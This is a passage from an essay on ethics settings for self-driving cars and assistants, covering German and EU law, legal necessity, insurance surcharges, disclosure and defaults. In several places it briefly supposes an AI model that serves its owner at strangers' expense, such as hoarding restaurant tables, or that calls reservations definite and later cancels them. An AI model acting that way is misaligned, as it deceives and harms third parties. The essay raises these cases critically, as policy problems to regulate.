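Citizens could also vote to give up some autonomy in return for safer roads. Bracanović replies that a majority can be wrong, and that nobody thinks a referendum settles whether abortion or capital punishment is right. That is true, but a vote can give a government the authority to impose a common rule without proving the rule correct. Parliaments set speed limits this way, and those limits also allow some deaths in exchange for other things people want.

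The practical objection to a mandatory setting is stronger. Contissa and colleagues warn that many people may refuse cars with a fixed impartial setting, even though the cars could be much safer than human drivers. In the last survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was almost two-thirds lower when the law required it to minimise casualties. The state could hardly force people to use the cars, since the Ethics Commission thought that greater safety alone could not justify making automated driving compulsory. One of its members, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, adds in *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, an interview with his university, TUM, that people must be able to switch the automation off. A driver who dislikes the mandatory setting can therefore drive the car herself, with all the risks of human error, and protect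 herself by reflex.

A less demanding mandate might lose fewer buyers. In Johanna's crash, where her car can spare three people by sacrificing her, its only rider, a law that fixed the ethical knob at 0.6 would still spare the three while giving buyers' lives some priority. The surveys did not test whether such a law would win buyers back.

### Bracanović's trilemma

Bracanović proposes having no ethics settings. He presents personal, mandatory and no settings as a trilemma and rejects the first two using two ethical traditions. Deontology, with Kant as its model, judges acts by duties, and utilitarianism judges them by their consequences. He calls a breach of either tradition's central principles "moral damage".

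Bracanović thinks personal settings fail by both Kantian and utilitarian standards because most owners will protect themselves. For Kant, acting from selfish motives is the opposite of acting morally, and nobody may use another person merely as a means. In Bracanović's example of a pizza delivery, the customer uses the driver to get a pizza and the driver uses the customer to earn a wage, which is fine because both agree. But nobody can presume that a pedestrian has agreed to die so that a passenger may live. Utilitarians, who count everyone's happiness equally, would object to the favouritism and to the extra deaths.

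Bracanović argues that a mandatory setting also uses people merely as means, with the state doing so instead of the owner. In his view, even a committee of ethicists that could freeze time before a crash and deliberate for as long as it liked would wrong the people in danger unless it consulted them.

His utilitarian argument against a mandatory setting is less obvious, since such a setting keeps deaths to a minimum. The argument relies on the setting's side effects. A surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy visitor and transplanting his organs, but most utilitarians reject this because people would become afraid of hospitals. Bracanović thinks impartial cars would cause a similar fear in more people, because nearly everyone uses the roads, while hardly anyone will ever be the one compatible donor in a hospital with five dying patients.

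He concedes that a mandatory impartial setting would save the most lives. But he prefers cars without settings, because he expects them to save more lives than cars with selfish settings and to do far less moral damage than either alternative.

The hospital comparison overlooks that the surgeon needs the visitor's organs to save the five patients, while a car that swerves to miss five people and hits a passer-by would have saved the five even if the pavement had been empty. The car harms the passer-by without using him to save anyone. The comparison works better as a warning about bystanders. Like the hospital visitor, someone on the pavement is safe until he is sacrificed for others, and people might well fear cars that would leave the road and hit them. Pedestrians have no such reason to fear a car that sacrifices its own passenger.

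Bracanović also uses an example from a 2019 article by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in which two companies' cars each prevent 80% of road deaths. For every 100 deaths today, 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians would still die with the first company's cars, and 2 passengers and 18 pedestrians with the second's. He reasons that if it is unfair to pedestrians to prevent the last 20% of deaths with selfish settings, it is equally unfair to individuals to prevent them with a mandatory one. But the second company's cars prevent none of those deaths, and are unfair because they shift eight of them from passengers to pedestrians. An impartial setting would lower the total, so the same objection does not apply to it.

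### A car has to steer somewhere

A car that brakes as hard as it can and stays in its lane has no rule for choosing between lives, so it fits Bracanović's definition. In the TUM interview, Lütge says this is the only option when a child appears on a narrow road between a cliff face and a drop, because programmers are not allowed to decide to sacrifice the driver. But an egoistic car would do the same in that case, because the driver survives and the child survives only if the car stops in time.

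In other crashes, staying in the lane endangers the passenger. Suppose a truck blocks the road and the car can save its lone passenger only by swerving into three people. The table compares several regimes in this crash and in Johanna's, assuming that everyone in the car's path dies. The 43% in the table is the share of drivers in Bergmann and colleagues' simulator who let three people die.

| Regime | Deaths if staying in lane kills three | Deaths if staying in lane kills the rider | Average |
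|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory impartial setting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free choice up to a knob position of 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free choice, 43% of owners selfish | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| No setting, car brakes in its lane | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All owners selfish | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the two crashes are equally common, cars without a setting cause fewer deaths than cars with a free choice of setting only when more than half of owners are selfish. Bracanović's ranking therefore depends on the assumption, built into his definition, that personal settings will be mostly selfish. That assumption may be right, since buyers could well be less generous than the drivers in the simulator.

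Cars also distribute risk when no crash is imminent. Suppose a car is passing a cyclist on a narrow road. Moving half a metre further out would cut the cyclist's risk of death by three in a billion but, because of oncoming traffic, raise the passenger's by one in a billion. A car that stays close to the cyclist behaves as if it had an altruism weight below one-third, even if nobody programmed one. A maker can leave out a rule for choosing between lives in a crash, but it still has to decide where in the lane the car drives.

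An assistant has even less room to be neutral because it always acts for somebody. If nothing in its instructions or training makes it consider other people, it behaves as if its altruism weight were 0. For example, it would hold three restaurant tables whenever that suited its owner.

### German and European rules

The Ethics Commission's twenty rules for automated driving require cars to put human life above animals and property when harm is unavoidable. Cars may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also may not "offset" victims against one another, although "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

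The commission struggled to reconcile the last two statements. In a 2006 case about hijacked aircraft, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The commission thought cars were different because a programmer does not know who the victims will be. If the programming lowers every road user's risk equally, it is beforehand in the interest of everyone, including the people it later kills. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Yet it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might be different when several people were already in immediate danger, but its members could not agree.

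The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is also hard to meet. For example, a salesman who drives alone all day could be safer if every car were selfish.

Two more of the commission's principles conflict in its hillside example. The commission would not require a car's user to sacrifice his life for others, but it held that people who create risks by travelling must not sacrifice uninvolved people. If the children on the road count as uninvolved, the car may sacrifice neither them nor the driver. Lütge's answer is to brake as well as possible, which avoids choosing a victim but leaves the children in the car's path.

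Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, adopted only some of this. In the text published by the German Federal Ministry of Justice, a car counts as autonomous only if its equipment includes an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and, when harm to people is unavoidable whichever way the car goes, does not weight them by personal characteristics. The act contains neither the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor a duty to save the larger number, so makers decide whether their cars do so. A June 2022 decree added the so-called Mercedes rule, a response to the manager's reported remark about saving the one in the car. It forbids makers to prioritize protecting an autonomous car's occupants over protecting people outside it.

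In August 2022 the European Commission put both principles into an EU regulation on fully automated vehicles. The regulation bans weighting people by personal characteristics and subordinating people outside the vehicle to those inside. The vehicle's avoidance strategy should also take account of how vulnerable other road users are, which requires the car to consider who is in front of it. Fully automated vehicles must also respect speed limits, so a profile like Tesla's Mad Max could not let them speed.

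Applied to the ethical knob, the regulation appears to require an altruism weight of at least 1. An owner could not turn the dial past the impartial midpoint towards egoism, but these two rules don't forbid her to turn it towards altruism. They don't specify how to add up harms. A car that minimises deaths would seem to comply, and so would one that follows Leben's rule and protects the worst-off person.

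*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left these rules unchanged. It made unlimited approvals possible for cars that park themselves, while other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. Because a self-parking car may go no faster than 30 km/h, lawmakers can demand that it avoid the dilemma altogether, and the car must avoid every collision with people who cross its path.

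UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The draft quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) required a system that cannot avoid a collision to "aim to mitigate its severity". That wording doesn't specify how to weigh one person's injuries against another's. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. A regulator looking for a hidden preference for passengers would therefore depend heavily on information from the maker.

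### Who can plead necessity

The law on driving also determines who is legally responsible for a death. Contissa and colleagues compare a human driver, a programmer who fixes the setting, and a passenger with an ethical knob. For each crash, they ask which of them could legally defend keeping the car on course.

| Result of staying on course | Human driver | Programmer of a fixed setting | Passenger with a knob |
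|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians die and one passer-by lives | Can appeal to the difference between killing and letting die | Doubtful | No say, because the car must choose the fewest deaths |
| One pedestrian dies and the passenger lives | Can plead necessity | Depends on the country | May plead necessity |
| Several pedestrians die and the passenger lives | Can plead necessity | No defence in any country | May plead necessity |

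Necessity is a legal defence for someone who breaks the law to escape danger. Its details vary between countries, but Contissa and colleagues identify two common requirements. The person must face a present danger of serious injury that they did not voluntarily cause and could not otherwise avoid, and their act must be proportionate to that danger. A driver about to die in a crash may meet both requirements.

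A programmer is not in danger himself, so he would have to plead necessity for killing one person to rescue another. Legal systems disagree on whether to allow that defence, and Santoni de Sio argued in 2017 that the law generally does not. Where it is not allowed, the programmer is in legal trouble whether the car kills the pedestrian or the passenger, because he has arbitrarily chosen between two lives. If the law prescribed the setting, a programmer who followed it would presumably have a defence, which gives makers a reason to prefer a mandate.

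The ethical knob gives the choice back to someone whose own life is at stake. The passenger foresaw the danger when she chose the setting, so Contissa and colleagues think necessity may excuse her for putting herself first. The excuse would protect her only from punishment, and she might still have to pay damages to the victims' families.

They treat the timing of her choice inconsistently. They hold that a passenger who chooses in advance can no longer appeal to the difference between killing and letting die. But choosing in advance also weakens the plea of necessity, because she is in no present danger when she sets the knob at home. The Ethics Commission observed that courts may find a human driver's act unlawful but not culpable, and that they judge this afterwards, in light of the special circumstances. It didn't think programmers could readily turn such judgements into general rules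 beforehand, and an owner would have the same difficulty. A court might reply that the danger is present when the car acts, and that the car acts for her. That reply is weaker if the car also carries a guest who had no part in choosing the setting.

Contissa and colleagues would also hold the maker liable if its knob allowed an illegal choice. For a fully automated car in the EU, illegal choices would probably include every setting on the egoistic side. Elsewhere the limit is unclear, because the necessity defence requires proportionality and no court has said how much more a passenger may value her own life than a stranger's. A cautious maker might limit the knob to clearly legal settings or leave it out.

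### How selfish the dial may be

Software researchers have proposed a similar division between law and personal choice. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) distinguishes "hard ethics", which legislation defines for everyone, from "soft ethics", the personal preferences to which a system should adapt. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) describes users who work through dilemmas and justify their decisions, with the aim of building software that preserves each user's preferences when she deals with autonomous systems. For the ethical knob, lawmakers would still have to decide which choices belong to hard ethics and which to the user.

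A numerical cap on egoism would stop makers from competing by offering ever more extreme settings, and it would limit the harm even if every owner turned the knob as far as the law allowed. Suppose the law requires an altruism weight of at least w, and the car must endanger either its passengers or people outside. It protects the passengers only if the expected deaths outside are less than 1/w times the expected deaths inside. With a cap at a knob position of 0.6, w is two-thirds, so a capped car can at worst cause one and a half times as many expected deaths as an impartial one. At 0.75 the limit is three times as many, and at 0.95 it is nineteen times.

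Makers could evade the cap with software that overestimates the danger to the passenger, which has the same effect as turning the knob past the limit. Regulators would therefore have to check the knob and also test what cars do in simulated crashes. The Ethics Commission proposed that a neutral body keep a catalogue of scenarios for such tests, and Lütge proposed that this body also test cars before they go on sale. The commission also ruled out self-learning systems that undermine its rules, which would stop an owner from gradually training her car to exceed the limit.

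A numerical cap is less suitable for assistants because they have no dial. A ban on lying or a limit of one reservation per evening would work better, although an owner could evade the reservation limit by using several assistants.

### Pricing selfishness

Contissa and colleagues suggest that passengers who choose selfish settings should pay higher insurance premiums or get less cover. The premium would work like the penalty in their simulation of self-adjusting knobs, except that the compensation paid to victims' families would determine its size. The higher premium would reduce each owner's advantage from the selfish setting, whatever other owners choose.

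Suppose, with invented figures, that only Johanna chooses the selfish setting. Each year she has a one-in-a-million chance of being the lone rider in such a crash, and her insurer pays £2 million for each person her car kills. Her setting adds three deaths to each crash, so it costs the insurer an extra £6 a year on average, which it adds to her premium. If avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of dying is worth £2 a year to her, she will choose the impartial setting. But if the insurer paid only £300,000 per death, the surcharge would be 90p and she would keep the selfish setting.

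The ratio of the compensation to the value she puts on her own life acts as an altruism weight. It is 1 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, and her car spares the three only if the ratio exceeds one-third. Unlike an appeal to car owners' shared interests, the surcharge also protects pedestrians, because their families can claim compensation.

The sums are small, however, and an owner who would pay £50 a year for her own safety would pay the £6. Richer owners would find it easier to buy priority over other people's lives. Insurers would also have few real crashes from which to calculate the right price. An owner could declare the impartial setting and then change it before a trip with her children, so the insurer would need a record of every change to catch her.

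The Ethics Commission warned that apparently voluntary monitoring schemes such as "pay as you drive" insurance could undermine a liberal society in much the same way as rules that cover every part of life. It was defending people's freedom to make unreasonable choices, including driving aggressively, but that freedom is a weaker justification for a setting that endangers others.

The losses that assistants cause are usually too small to insure. A restaurant can charge for a late cancellation, but a group that couldn't get a table will probably never learn which assistant was responsible. Deposits and cancellation fees are therefore more practical than a surcharge based on the owner's setting.

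### Showing the setting

A selfish setting benefits its owner partly because other people cannot see it. If cars disclosed their settings to each other, owners could use conditional settings that spare only cars that would spare them in return. Disclosing settings to insurers would help them set premiums, and disclosing them to investigators would help courts decide who was responsible for a crash.

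Publishing only overall figures could make matters worse, because impartial owners would learn that others were taking advantage of them but not whom to treat differently. The figures protect people only if lawmakers act on them.

Current European rules do not require fully automated vehicles to record an ethics setting. The European Commission's regulation requires them to record such things as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, the time and place, and the software version. An investigator could use the software version to find out which rules the maker had installed, but if owners could adjust those rules, the vehicle would also have to record the owner's setting.

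A compulsory display would also conflict with the Ethics Commission's principle that owners and users decide whether to pass on their vehicle's data. An owner could evade the requirement by tampering with the record, and a maker could evade it by supplying software that doesn't behave as the displayed number indicates. European law requires stored data to be protected against manipulation, but that would not reveal when an accurately recorded setting misrepresents how the car behaves.

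For assistants, disclosing intentions would be more useful than disclosing a number. A restaurant that learns a reservation is provisional can ask for a deposit or give the table to someone else. An assistant could appear to comply by calling every reservation definite and cancelling two of them later, so restaurants would need to check whether it has kept its past reservations.

### Starting from impartial

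An impartial default would stop makers from shipping a selfish one to win buyers, or because they expect few people to change it. It would also spare owners who don't want to think about fatal crashes from having to choose. Owners determined to be selfish could still change the setting, so the default would do little if most owners already wanted the selfish one.

A carmaker could undermine the impartial default without changing it. It could ask every new owner, "Protect my family first?", with a large button for yes, or include the selfish setting in a package of comfort features. An owner who turned the knob for one trip with a child might also forget to turn it back. To prevent this, the law could require the car to return to the impartial setting at the start of each journey. Owners who wanted the selfish setting would then have to choose it again every time, and some would probably stop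 bothering.

Defaults matter even more for assistants, because most owners will never write instructions about how to treat strangers. A sensible default would hold only one restaurant table, keep promises and bargain firmly but honestly. Developers could weaken it through the suggestions an assistant makes. If an assistant asks, "Shall I hold a few more tables, just in case?", an owner who taps yes changes how it treats other diners without noticing that she has made an ethical choice. A rule on defaults would have to cover such suggestions too.
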